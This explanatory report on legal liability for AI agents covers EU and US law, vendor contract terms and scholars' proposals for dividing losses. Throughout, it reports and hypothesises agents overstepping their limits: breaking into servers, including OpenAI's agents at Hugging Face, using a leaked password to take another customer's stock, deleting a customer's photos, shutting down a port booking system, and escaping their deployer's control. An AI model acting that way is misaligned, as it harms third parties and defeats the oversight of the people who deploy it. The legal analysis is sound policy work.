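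Germany's act keeps the discoverability defence, except for genetically engineered products. It also lets an expert examine source code or training data while only the other side's lawyers see the results, at least at first. The Bundestag asked the government to consider compulsory insurance for the EU representatives of foreign manufacturers. That could be important for AI agents, since most of them run on models made by American companies, and a representative with little money could not pay a victim much compensation.

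### The AI Liability Directive

The Commission had proposed the new product rules on 28 September 2022, together with an AI Liability Directive (Wery, 2022, *Responsabilité des dommages créés par l'IA*). The directive dealt with claims that depend on fault and would not have created strict liability. It would have applied to deployers as well as developers, to businesses' losses as well as consumers', and to any type of damage that national law compensates.

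The withdrawn directive's main contribution was a presumption of causation. Courts would have presumed that the defendant's fault had influenced the AI system's output, or its failure to produce one, if this was reasonably likely. For the presumption to apply, the claimant would also have had to prove that the defendant had breached a duty of care meant to prevent the kind of damage she suffered, and that the output or failure had caused the damage. The defendant could have tried to rebut the presumption.

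The repair shop might be at fault for giving the agent access to the whole laptop when it needed only the temporary files. The customer would have to prove this fault and the deletion of her photos. The court would then presume that the excessive access led the agent to delete them. But she hardly needs that presumption, because the agent could not have deleted the photos without access to them. The presumption would help her more if the shop's fault were ignoring a safety bulletin or failing to watch the agent, because she can't easily show what the agent would have done otherwise.

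The proposal treated high-risk AI systems, as the EU's AI Act defines them, differently from other systems. For ordinary systems such as the shop's agent, the presumption would have applied only if the court found causation excessively difficult to prove. For high-risk systems, a claimant could also have asked for evidence, and if the defendant withheld it, the court would have presumed a breach of duty. A deployer's failure to monitor a high-risk system, or to suspend it when necessary, could have counted as the required fault.

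The preamble excluded cases in which an AI system only gave advice and a person assessed it before acting. The Commission thought causation was no harder to prove in those cases than in cases without AI. If an officer had approved a housing applicant's rejection in 20 seconds, the applicant would therefore have had to argue that the officer had not assessed the system's advice, much the same argument as under Article 22 of the GDPR.

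### Why the Commission withdrew it

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it intended to withdraw the proposal because it saw no foreseeable agreement. It formally withdrew the proposal on 6 October, according to Touati, Stoliarchuk and colleagues (2026) in *Responsabilité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle défectueux*. They note that EU law has no general civil liability regime of its own for AI.

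There was a reasonable case for withdrawing the AI liability directive. The new product rules already help victims to get evidence and prove causation, and companies had only just begun to prepare for the AI Act. The directive's presumption of causation also depended on fault, which each member state defines in its own way. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, argued in April 2025 that a directive would not have produced uniform rules because countries would have implemented it differently. Countries also have to implement the product liability directive themselves, but it forbids them from adopting stricter or milder rules, while the AI proposal would have let them adopt rules more favourable to claimants.

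The main argument against the withdrawal is that the product liability rules do not replace the directive. They do not apply to most deployers, and they do not cover businesses' losses, discrimination or pure financial loss. Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament in charge of the proposal, opposed the withdrawal. In a paper for Austria's parliament, ÖAW-ITA's *KI-Agenten* (2025), the Austrian Academy of Sciences asked who pays when an agent makes a payment its user did not intend, and saw a need for clarification. The directive would have answered only part of that question, because it would have made claims easier to prove without expanding the kinds of loss that national law compensates. German law, for example, does not generally compensate pure financial loss caused by simple carelessness outside a contract.

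In a July 2025 study for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee, the law professor Andrea Bertolini argued for going further than the Commission had, with strict liability for high-risk AI systems and a single operator responsible to the victim. The victim would then not have to work out which of several companies had caused the harm. Parliament had proposed something similar in 2020, with operators of high-risk systems strictly liable for up to €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for damage to property.

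This would be an improvement for someone injured by a high-risk system, but it may not help with most agents. If "high-risk" means the same as in the AI Act, the repair shop's agent would not qualify. According to the Austrian paper, agents in general probably do not. An agent's potential for harm depends on its permissions as well as its purpose, and the study's approach would leave victims of a clean-up tool that can access a whole laptop no better off than they are now.

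### Provider and deployer under the AI Act

The AI Act regulates conduct and does not itself give victims compensation. Digitalisierung & Recht's *KI-Agenten und KI-Verordnung* explains that the Act has no separate category for agents but assigns duties to everyone in the chain. A company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, counts as its provider if it markets or uses the system under its own name. The repair shop is only a deployer, but it would be both provider and deployer if it built an agent for internal use under its own name.

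The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. Most of these qualify because of their purpose, such as assessing job applicants or creditworthiness. The housing association's repairs agent is not high-risk, but its letting agent might be if it rates applicants' creditworthiness or decides who gets public housing assistance.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when they are relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. This is close to effective control as defined at the start. The provider must build it in, and Article 26 requires the deployer to use it. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system and keep the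 logs it controls for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

Under Article 25, a deployer can become a provider and take on all of a provider's heavier duties. If the association takes a general-purpose agent that nobody has classified as high-risk and uses it for a high-risk purpose, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system, and the original provider no longer counts as the provider of that system. The association would then have to document and test a model it didn't train, which gives it a good reason to buy a product meant for selecting tenants or to leave the selection to its staff.

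It is less clear whether the change of role also makes a deployer the manufacturer under the Product Liability Directive. The directive's preamble treats providers under the AI Act as manufacturers, but the AI Act's Article 25 changes roles for the purposes of that Act, and the directive has its own test for modifications. The answer could matter a great deal to a patient if a hospital used an AI office assistant to decide which emergencies to treat first, but it would matter little to a rejected housing applicant, who has suffered no damage that the directive covers.

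### Which duties apply now

The duties in Articles 14, 25 and 26 do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the AI Act in July and moved the date for high-risk systems defined by their purpose to 2 December 2027, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports. The postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the act's Chapter III, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and those sections contain all three articles. For high-risk systems built into other products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026).

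Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required providers to make sure that people who deal directly with an AI system are told that it is one. According to Digitalisierung & Recht, the Commission's July 2026 guidelines also seem to call for an agent acting for someone to disclose who that is. The guidelines aren't binding, but such a disclosure would help a victim identify the deployer, which she must do before she can sue.

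### Does a breach of the AI Act help a claimant?

A provider's breach will help a claimant who sues under the Product Liability Directive. If a product does not comply with mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the damage the claimant suffered, the court must presume that it is defective. From December 2027, a high-risk system without a working way to stop it, or without the logging that the act requires, could therefore count as defective unless its maker proved otherwise. The claimant would still have to show a kind of damage that the directive covers, which most victims of systems that sort job applicants or borrowers could not do.

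A deployer's breach has no such effect, because the directive gives no claim against someone who only deploys a system. The claimant would have to rely on national law, under which a court could treat the failure to monitor a system as evidence of carelessness. In Germany, she could also argue that Article 26 is meant to protect people like her. Breaking such a law can make the defendant liable even for pure financial loss, but the German courts would have to decide whether Article 26 qualifies. Either way, she would normally have to prove that the breach caused her loss. The withdrawn directive would have made that easier to prove.

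Suppose that in 2028 the housing association's letting agent is a high-risk system, and an untrained officer approves the wrongful rejection of an applicant. The association has broken Article 26, but the applicant must show that a trained officer would have noticed the mistake. The association could cite the mammography experiment to argue that even a trained one would probably have missed it. The applicant has a much stronger case if the association ignored a warning about the agent and let it keep sending rejections by itself, because a suspended agent would not have sent hers.

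## The AI Agent Accountability Act and contracts that make the customer responsible

The directive that the European Commission withdrew would have helped victims sue careless deployers. In the United States, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026, after the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents. The Act would make some deployers and developers criminally liable, but only for hacking. Some developers' standard contracts make customers responsible for what agents do. These contracts cannot protect developers from prosecution, but they can pass much of the cost of a lawsuit to customers.

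### What the bill would punish

The bill has separate rules for developers and deployers, which it calls operators, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. A developer would be liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place when it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent was capable of hacking. An operator would be liable under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) if it knowingly runs an agent that "recklessly" causes damage or loss by hacking. Neither rule would apply to an agent that buys an unwanted boiler or sends a false tip to the police, because those acts are not hacking.

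The developer rule removes the biggest obstacle to a prosecution under current law, the need to prove that somebody intended the break-in. Prosecutors could easily meet the first half of the new test, because the leading developers measure how well their models can hack. Most cases would therefore depend on whether the developer's safeguards were reasonable. If the developer could show that they were, it would have a defence whatever its agent had done. The rule also reduces the perverse incentive not to read an agent's reasoning, because a developer that avoids finding out may still have had reason to know.

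The operator rule is harder to interpret. In American criminal law, being reckless usually means consciously ignoring a serious and unjustified risk, and a court that regards an agent as a tool can't find that state of mind in it. Perhaps the recklessness has to be the operator's. Otherwise a business might commit a crime just by switching on an agent that later did something a reckless person would do. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* quotes a newspaper article in which Hawley wrote that users would be liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way".

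A criminal case requires proof beyond reasonable doubt and can end in prison. Hawley says the bill would increase the existing penalties, and Murphy wants the heads of big AI companies to "face prison time" if they don't develop AI responsibly. Victims can already bring civil suits under the CFAA if they have lost at least $5,000, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). The bill would also make developers civilly liable under its new test.

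The federal and state attorneys general could also ask a court to stop an operator or developer that commits a hacking offence, attempts one or conspires to commit one. Such an order could be the most useful remedy against an agent that is still breaking into computer systems, but it would be harder to get before the first break-in because attempt and conspiracy normally require intent.

Congress had not passed the bill by 9 November, when Dickinson Wright, an American law firm, published its analysis. President Trump has repeatedly rejected new regulation of AI. If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

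### A small business and its supplier

Suppose a heating company in Ohio with six employees buys an agent to order parts. The owner tells it to get 12 pumps by Friday, but the supplier's website shows none in stock. The agent finds a password that one of the supplier's employees accidentally published, logs in to the stock system and reassigns another customer's pumps to the heating company. The supplier spends $18,000 investigating the intrusion and correcting its records.

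Under current law, the owner has a good defence to a criminal charge because she didn't intend the intrusion. Under the bill, the case would depend on whether she was reckless, since she knowingly ran the agent. If she gave the agent an ordinary customer account and it had never done anything like this before, she was not reckless. But if it had used somebody else's password in March, and she saw this in the log and left the agent running because the pumps arrived on time, she ignored a risk she knew about. If the bill is about the agent's behaviour rather than hers, she could be guilty in either case.

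The developer's test applies to the firms that supplied the agent. The company that built the agent may not have trained the language model, but it can read what the developer publishes about the model's hacking skills, so it probably had reason to know. It could also have stopped the agent from using any password the customer had not supplied, a safeguard that is fairly easy to add.

Panellists at the October event in Washington that Keith covered pointed out that responsibility is less clear if the model is open and several firms have modified it. If the original developer trained the model to refuse to hack and the agent builder trained the refusals away, the builder should answer for removing that safeguard.

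### A developer's own tests

A company that tests its own agent is both its developer and its operator. The bill could not apply to OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face in July, because the US Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws. Prosecutors would have a much stronger case if a similar attack happened in 2027.

The developer in such a case would know about the agent's abilities, since the test was meant to measure them. It would have to defend its safeguards. In July, OpenAI had isolated the agents' machines but left out its monitors and the safeguards that customers' versions include. Jurors could reasonably disagree about whether that was enough.

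Testing a model without the safeguards that customers get should not by itself count against a developer. Developers do this to find out what the model can do, and a law that punished it would discourage tests that reveal danger. The relevant safeguards in a test are isolation and monitoring. By that standard, Anthropic might have had more trouble than OpenAI, even though its agents did less damage, because its test environment was connected to the internet and nobody had properly checked whether it was.

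To convict the company as an operator, prosecutors would have to find recklessness among its staff. At OpenAI, the relevant knowledge was split between teams. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court let jurors combine what different employees knew, but other courts have been wary of this. If prosecutors can't combine that knowledge, a company would be harder to convict if its teams don't talk to each other.

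### Should carelessness with an agent be a crime?

Hawley's favourite argument for the bill is that an AI agent is a product, and that a company whose faulty product hurts people has to pay. This argument supports compensation more than prison, so it better fits another of his bills, the AI LEAD Act. That bill would classify AI systems as products so that people can bring product liability claims, according to Senator Hawley's office in *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*.

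The better argument for criminal penalties is that some companies can easily afford to pay damages. Hawley predicts that developers would train their agents more carefully if they were liable for the results. The current alternative to liability is largely voluntary. Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* that, at a Senate hearing on 30 September, Senator Richard Blumenthal dismissed the White House's "morally binding" safety pledge because companies could stop feeling bound by it. The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

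Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told the senators that OpenAI's reports would read like a confession if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). His comparison relies on inferring a developer's criminal intent from its agent's unlawful act, which the experts on the Washington panel warned against.

The bill mostly avoids that objection, at least in its rule for developers, because that rule depends on what the developer itself knew and what precautions it took. The remaining worry is that the bill would send people to prison for carelessness. "Had reason to know" is close to the standard for negligence, and a developer who knows that an agent can hack doesn't thereby know that it will, just as we don't normally expect a locksmith to break into houses because he can open most front doors.

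American law sometimes punishes people for harm they neither intended nor knew about. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rodents in a warehouse, because he had the authority to fix the problem and had not done so. But he was fined only $250, so the case is weak support for imprisoning executives. A bill that reserved prison for developers who knew of the danger would be easier to defend.

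Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer quoted by Johnson, thinks developers now know that agents break into things. He argues that only the first company whose agent did this could say it was unaware. His argument is persuasive for a developer whose research team studies such incidents, but less so for the owner of the heating company, who may never have heard of Hugging Face.

Leonard Bailey, who used to head a cybersecurity unit at the Department of Justice, has a different doubt. He told Johnson that laws like the CFAA are supposed to be neutral about technology, so it is unclear whether amending the act for agents would help. Under the bill, somebody might be guilty of a crime if their AI agent accidentally got into a server and did damage, but not if a badly written ordinary program did the same. There is some justification for treating agents differently, since an ordinary program does not look for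 a password when it is denied access, but criminal liability could then depend on which programs the courts count as agents.

### "Solely responsible"

Dickinson Wright notes that while the senators try to make developers liable, one of the biggest providers has been rewriting its contracts to make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. The law firm does not name the provider, but the description fits Meta, whose updated terms put responsibility for AI errors entirely on customers, according to *Meta's New Commercial Terms* in the National Law Review. Customers could not negotiate the terms, and a business that disagreed with them was supposed to stop using Meta's products commercially.

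The terms were due to take effect on 30 October. Meta later planned to introduce its updated business and advertising terms on 20 November but has paused them, as Southern (2026) reports in *Meta Pauses Its Updated Business And Ad Terms Due Nov. 20*.

Similar clauses are already in force elsewhere. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make users responsible for "all Actions", meaning what the software does on their behalf, such as manipulating other software or interacting with other systems. Anthropic warns that these actions may not "operate as you intended". Despite their name, the terms also apply to a business that uses an individual Claude Pro subscription, so the heating company could easily be bound by them.

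Anthropic excludes its liability as far as the law allows. If that exclusion fails, it limits what it owes a customer to $100 or the last six months' fees, whichever is greater. For a customer who pays $20 a month, the limit is $120. For businesses trying out unfinished "beta" services, Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* cap its liability at $1,000 or the last 12 months' fees, whichever is less. If the heating company paid $150 a month for a beta agent and had to give its supplier $18,000, it could recover at most $1,000 from Anthropic and would bear the other $17,000 itself.

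The supplier might prefer to sue Anthropic, which has more money. But the consumer terms also contain an indemnity, a promise by the customer to cover Anthropic's losses from claims related to the customer's actions or use of the service. If the supplier won $18,000 from Anthropic, Anthropic could ask the heating company to cover the $18,000 and Anthropic's lawyers' fees. The cap would not protect the heating company, because it limits only what Anthropic pays. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, describes a similar indemnity in Anthropic's commercial contracts.

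Under these terms, a developer that has paid for a defect in its model may recover the money from the deployer, although one would usually expect the deployer to recover from the developer. Many American courts will not make a customer pay for a company's own negligence unless the contract is very clear about it. The heating company could argue that its contract is not clear enough, but doing so could cost more than $18,000.

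There is a fair case for such clauses, because a developer that charges $20 a month can't know whether a customer will connect its agent to a recipe collection or a hospital's payroll. The customer chooses the accounts, instructions and task, and it would be odd to make the developer insure all those choices for the same price. Anthropic says in its consumer terms that it would not offer the service without the limits.

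But developers do accept some large risks on their customers' behalf. Anthropic promises to defend business customers who are sued for infringing copyright, patents or trademarks by using Claude, according to ConductAtlas' *IP Indemnification by Anthropic*. Mondaq's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers* reports that Anthropic introduced this protection in January 2024, after Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and others had begun offering something similar.

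The copyright promise doesn't help a deployer whose agent hacks a supplier. Even for copyright, the 2024 version excluded claims that arose from combining Claude with other companies' technology, which agents usually depend on. Still, the promise shows that developers can take on a risk when competition for customers pushes them to. If enough large customers refuse to buy agents without protection against claims over break-ins, some developer may start to offer it.

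### What a contract cannot move

The supplier never agreed to Anthropic's terms, so those terms cannot stop the supplier from suing Anthropic. They can only decide whether Anthropic or its customer ultimately bears the loss, and only if both can pay. If an agent caused $5 million of damage, an indemnity from a company with six employees would be worth very little, and the developer would bear nearly all of whatever a court ordered it to pay.

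A contract does not remove duties to the state either. The European housing association remains the controller of its applicants' data regardless of its vendor's terms on responsibility, and a vendor that acts as a processor keeps its own duties under the GDPR. If the Hawley and Murphy bill became law, a developer could not use a contract to transfer a prison sentence to its customer, and American courts would be reluctant to let a company pass on a criminal fine.

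Civil damages under the bill, however, could still fall on the customer. If the supplier proves that the agent's developer had reason to know of the danger and lacked reasonable safeguards, the developer would pay the supplier and then demand reimbursement from the heating company under the indemnity. That would defeat much of the purpose of Hawley's proposal, because a developer that can recover its damages from customers has less reason to improve its safeguards. A court might refuse to enforce the indemnity as contrary to public policy, but Congress could remove the doubt by barring developers from passing on liability for their own missing safeguards. California's AB 316, which bars defendants from blaming the AI, does not address such indemnities.

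Contracts can also add to a deployer's duties. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), which took effect on 12 November, applies to businesses that build products on Claude and to the people who use those products. The law firm Marks & Clerk points out in *Be Nice To Claude* (2026) that a company can therefore face consequences for its customers' behaviour. The policy also requires human oversight of high-impact decisions about people. A housing association that let Claude reject applicants by itself could breach both Article 22 of the GDPR and its contract. Anthropic could then suspend the association's access, which might affect it sooner than any fine.

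### Responsible for a model it cannot inspect

Anthropic tells users not to rely on the agent's actions without "independently confirming their accuracy". This is reasonable advice for an email the agent has drafted, but for an agent that takes hundreds of steps while its owner is asleep, it's close to advice not to use the product. Chris Painter, the president of METR, told the senators that agents work so fast and do so much that detailed human supervision is often impossible.

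The owner of the heating company can't inspect the model, and the consumer terms forbid her to reverse-engineer the software. They also let Anthropic change the service without notice. Anthropic can sometimes see more of what her agent does than she can, because for certain models on its business plans it may keep and review what customers send and what the model produces.

Suppose her agent has ordered parts for a year without trouble. On Monday the developer replaces the model with a more persistent one, and on Tuesday the agent can't find any pumps and breaks into the supplier's system. The agent used the heating company's account and acted for its benefit, so the supplier sues the company. If the court treats the agent's act as the company's own, the company may have to pay even though the owner made no mistake that she could have noticed. She asks the developer for the money, and the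 developer cites the cap on its liability.

If the bill's operator rule depends on her own recklessness, it would treat her more leniently than the contract does. She didn't ignore any risk she knew about, so she would have committed no crime, but under the contract she would still lose $17,000. The developer, which changed the model and could have tested it first, would lose $1,000.

She did have some control. If the product offered those settings, she could have limited the agent to the supplier's public website or required it to ask her before using a new password. It would be hard to object to a clause that made her responsible for the permissions she chose. The clauses in Anthropic's consumer terms go much further, because they cover "all Actions", including those that result from a change she did not know about and could not have refused.

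A large company can often negotiate better terms, such as notice before the model changes, the right to stay on the old version for a few months, and a higher liability cap for break-ins. The heating company has to accept the standard terms or order its pumps by phone instead of using an agent.

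## Scholars' proposals for dividing liability

The heating company loses $17,000 because the developer wrote the contract and then changed the model. Legal scholars have proposed rules that would divide such losses differently. Many of these scholars would make someone pay without proof of carelessness, but they disagree about who should pay and what to do if that party has no money.

### Showing a supplier what the agent may do

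Hacker and Holweg's *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents* (2026) proposes contract rules for the EU. By default, a contract made by an agent would bind its deployer, even if no human had looked at it. Limits the deployer had set on the agent would not bind an outsider who neither knew nor should have known about them. German law already treats limits on managing directors this way. If a company forbids its director to sign contracts over €50,000 and he signs one for €80,000, the contract still binds the company.

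That alone would be hard on deployers, so Hacker and Holweg add a "traffic light". Before using an agent, the deployer would choose a standard grade of authority for it, based on how risky its tasks are. People dealing with the agent would see a colour, and their software would read the same limits from a certificate. With such a certificate, the boiler supplier's software would have read the housing association's £500 limit and should have refused the £3,000 order. A court would not have to guess what a sensible supplier would have believed.

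Hacker and Holweg also want a statute to list transactions that no agent may conclude, or may conclude only with extra safeguards. They suggest listing sales of core assets, changes to a company's structure, and commitments above a fixed value, perhaps €1 million depending on the sector. They argue that outsiders can manipulate an agent with planted instructions, and that a company should not lose its headquarters because of an email containing them. But a value threshold would miss smaller transactions that together exceed it. An agent could make four purchases of €900,000 each without anyone meaning to evade the rule.

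Their Air Canada example is less convincing than the boiler example. They suggest that the airline could have authorised its chatbot to give information and sell ordinary tickets but not to grant rebates, so any promise it made about rebates would have been void. But the chatbot gave wrong information rather than granting a rebate, and giving information was within its authority. A rule about void contracts doesn't address damages for a misleading statement.

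For high-risk systems under the AI Act, Hacker and Holweg would require a schedule of human reviews with minimum intervals and written results. They would also require developers of general-purpose models to share information with a deployer that becomes a provider by using an agent for a high-risk purpose. Without that duty, the deployer has no right to the documents it needs.

None of this helps a stranger whose server the agent breaks into, because she has no contract with the deployer.

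### Dogs, foxes and wolves

Jordi Weinstock, Jonathan Zittrain and Joshua Joseph of Harvard draw on medieval English animal law to address harm to strangers. They sort AI systems by how dangerous and how "domesticated" they are. Weinstock explains in Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026) that domestication means a system's relationship to a responsible party, or how far somebody can control it.

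Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* compares AI systems to animals, based on how dangerous they are and whether they have an owner. Air Canada's chatbot is like a Pomeranian, because it does little damage and has a clear owner, who pays for it. A system that helps a hospital decide which emergency patients to treat first is like a pit bull, which also has an owner but needs closer regulation. Open models are like foxes, because thousands of developers copy and modify them and nobody is responsible for every version. People mostly tolerate foxes, although a creator who knowingly shares a malicious model could still be liable. An agent that empties somebody's cryptocurrency wallet and that nobody can trace is like a wolf, which is dangerous and has no owner. Weinstock adds stray dogs, for agents that somebody started and forgot.

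The most practical part of the framework is a digital collar, a set of data that identifies an agent's owner and permissions. A bank could block agents without one from its website. *Law at the Speed of AI* has a similar plan, in which a registry ties each agent to a legal person and organisations admit only registered agents. Collars would make it much easier to find out whom to sue after an ordinary transaction goes wrong. They would be less useful against break-ins, since an agent can break in without being admitted, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

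The framework is least clear about an agent whose deployer has lost control of it. "Domesticated" covers both having an owner and obeying one, and an escaped agent has an owner it doesn't obey. Harvard Magazine treats the attack on Hugging Face as a version of the wolf scenario. But those agents had an obvious owner with plenty of money, OpenAI, which would benefit if they were classified as wolves.

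Modern animal law handles escapes better. Under England's Animals Act 1971, the keeper of an animal of a dangerous species is liable for the damage it does, even if he was careful. If the animal escapes, he remains its keeper until someone else takes it over. If the same rule applied to AI agents, losing control of an agent would not end the deployer's responsibility for it.

The keeper of an ordinary dog is broadly liable only if he knew that the animal had a dangerous tendency. This knowledge requirement would need some adjustment for software, because one agent's break-in, unlike one dog's bite, provides a good deal of evidence about others, namely all the agents that run on the same model.

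### Who should pay if an agent shuts down a port?

Strict liability, which makes owners pay regardless of fault, compensates victims, and scholars also defend it as a way to prevent harm. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes liability as a financial reason to find and fix risks before a release, but whether this incentive works depends on who has to pay.

Suppose a freight company uses an agent to book slots for its lorries at a port. Each year there is a 1% chance that the agent finds no free slots, breaks into the booking system and shuts it down, which costs the port and other hauliers €5 million. The expected harm is therefore €50,000 a year. The freight company can confine the agent to the public booking page and have an employee handle anything unusual. These limits cost €10,000 a year and cut the risk to a fifth of its original level. The agent's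 developer can train it to give up when there are no slots. This costs €2,000 a year for each customer and halves the risk, whether or not the freight company adopts its limits.

With neither precaution, the total expected cost is €50,000. It falls to €27,000 with the developer's fix alone and €20,000 with the deployer's limits alone. With both, it is €17,000 (€12,000 for the precautions and €5,000 of remaining harm), so a good rule should lead both the developer and the deployer to take their precautions.

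Assume for now that both companies can pay, that they act only to save money, and that they don't bargain with each other.

| Who pays for the harm | Deployer's limits | Developer's fix | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither company | No | No | €50,000 |
| The deployer | Yes | No | €20,000 |
| The developer | No | Yes | €27,000 |
| Deployer 80%, developer 20% | Yes | No | €20,000 |
| Deployer 55%, developer 45% | Yes | Yes | €17,000 |
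| Both, with full recourse against whoever skipped its precaution | Yes | Yes | €17,000 |
| Whoever was careless, if courts always find out | Yes | Yes | €17,000 |

A company that pays for none of the harm has no reason to prevent it, so if only the deployer or only the developer is strictly liable, only that company will take precautions.

Splitting the harm by fixed shares can produce both precautions, but only if the deployer bears between 50% and 60%. Once the developer has made its fix, the limits prevent another €20,000 of harm, so the deployer must bear more than half of the harm before it will spend €10,000 on them. Once the limits are in place, the fix prevents only €5,000, so the developer must bear more than 40% before it will spend €2,000. A court that knew none of these figures would choose a share in that range only by luck. Juries have a further difficulty if they think the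 software itself was partly to blame. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* uses the term "blame leakage" for the part of the AI's share that doesn't pass to the deployer.

Recourse works over a much wider range of figures. Both companies are strictly liable to the victims, and a company that took its precaution can then recover everything from one that didn't. If both took care, the deployer bears the loss. The developer therefore spends €2,000 to avoid an expected liability of €10,000, and the deployer spends €10,000 to cut its expected liability from €25,000 to €5,000. A court still has to decide who was careless, but that dispute is between the companies, and the victims have already been paid.

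Negligence also produces both precautions under ideal conditions. Trout (2025) points out in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that economists derive such results by assuming rational, fully informed parties and properly functioning courts. In reality, victims may fail to prove carelessness. If they could prove that the freight company was careless in only a third of cases, its expected liability for skipping the limits would fall from €25,000 to about €8,300, and it would skip them.

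This problem of proof is the best argument for strict liability. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) considers strict liability viable where AI's complexity hides the mistake, but notes that tort law has mostly not moved in that direction. *Acting with AI* (2026) prefers to keep fault and change the burden of proof. If a developer or deployer controlled the logs and they are missing, incomplete or easy to alter, that would count as evidence against it. This would remove the incentive to keep poor records, but courts would still have to decide which precautions were reasonable. They may soon have to do so. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the company tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

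Strict liability also affects whether a company uses an agent at all. Suppose the booking agent saves the freight company €15,000 a year. Under negligence, the company pays €10,000 for limits and perhaps €2,000 more in the agent's price, so it still saves money. But other people bear another €5,000 of expected harm, which brings the agent's total cost to €17,000, more than it saves. Under strict liability, the company would have to pay for that harm too and would go back to booking slots by phone, which is the right result in this case.

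Bargaining could make the simpler rules work. A deployer that is liable for all the harm would gain €5,000 from the developer's fix, so it should be willing to pay the €2,000 for it. A developer that is liable for all the harm would gain €20,000 from the limits, so it could refuse to sell without them. The second bargain is more realistic, because a developer can build limits into its product, while a freight company can't check how the developer trained the model. This is a decent reason to choose the developer if a legislature wants only one party to be liable.

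### A deployer with €500,000

Now suppose the deployer alone is liable and has only €500,000. It can't lose more than that, so a 1% risk costs it €5,000 a year and a 0.2% risk costs it €1,000. The limits would save it €4,000 but cost €10,000, so it skips them. If the port shuts down, at least €4.5 million of the victims' losses go uncompensated. Economists call such a company judgment-proof.

Making the developer liable for any damages the deployer leaves unpaid helps. After its own fix, the developer would still face a 0.5% chance of paying €4.5 million. The deployer's limits would save the developer €18,000 a year, so the developer would gain by building them in or even paying for them.

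Compulsory insurance deals with the problem more directly. If the freight company had to carry €5 million of cover, a premium that matched the risk would be about €50,000 without limits and €10,000 with them, plus the insurer's costs. The company would save €40,000 in premiums by spending €10,000. This works only if the premium depends on the limits, so the insurer has to check them. Otherwise insurance makes things worse, because somebody else pays for the company's carelessness. Trout lists the usual remedies, including deductibles, monitoring, and refusing to pay when a customer breaks the policy's terms. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, add that insurance will probably not work without liability, because a company that owes nothing for the harm has little to insure.

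Requiring deployers to buy insurance amounts to a ban if nobody sells it. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that American state regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI from corporate policies. Specialist insurers offer up to $25–50 million per customer, which would easily cover the port. But most of that cover isn't available to businesses that use another company's model, as nearly all small deployers do.

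The insurance market for AI may grow without help. CSIS cites two insurance law scholars, Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, who expect the worries about AI to prove exaggerated and a dedicated market to develop as it did for cyberattacks. But cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and insurers learned to price the risk without learning to verify what their customers did about it. Schwarcz and Wolff's *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025) is subtitled "Lessons From Cyber Insurance". A legislature that wants insurance to prevent harm should probably fund incident data and independent inspections before it requires anyone to buy a policy.

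### The nuclear model

For much larger disasters, many proposals copy the Price-Anderson Act, which the United States passed in 1957 because private insurers would not cover nuclear power on their own. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes it as strict liability for reactor operators, backed by private and public insurance. Each operator carries private insurance. If an accident costs more than that insurance covers, the whole industry contributes afterwards, and the government backs both layers.

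In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposes a version of this for events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Only the model's developer would be liable. Its liability would be strict, and the law would cap the amount and require insurance. Bankruptcy already caps what a company can pay, and Trout would set the legal cap well above that, so the cap need not invite carelessness. He wants only one party to be liable because this reduces litigation and insurers' total risk, which lets them offer the industry more cover. Insurance also corrects for overconfidence, since the developers that grow fastest may be those that most underestimate the danger.

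Trout's 2025 paper recommends a narrow insurance mandate for catastrophic risks and a specialised insurer, ideally one that the developers own together. Trout hopes that insurers would then act like regulators, as they have with nuclear reactors. Nuclear insurers send engineers to inspect plants. When its warnings were ignored, the industry's own safety body once took them to a power company's board, and the chief executive lost his job. Trout now works for a company that insures AI, though it did not fund the paper.

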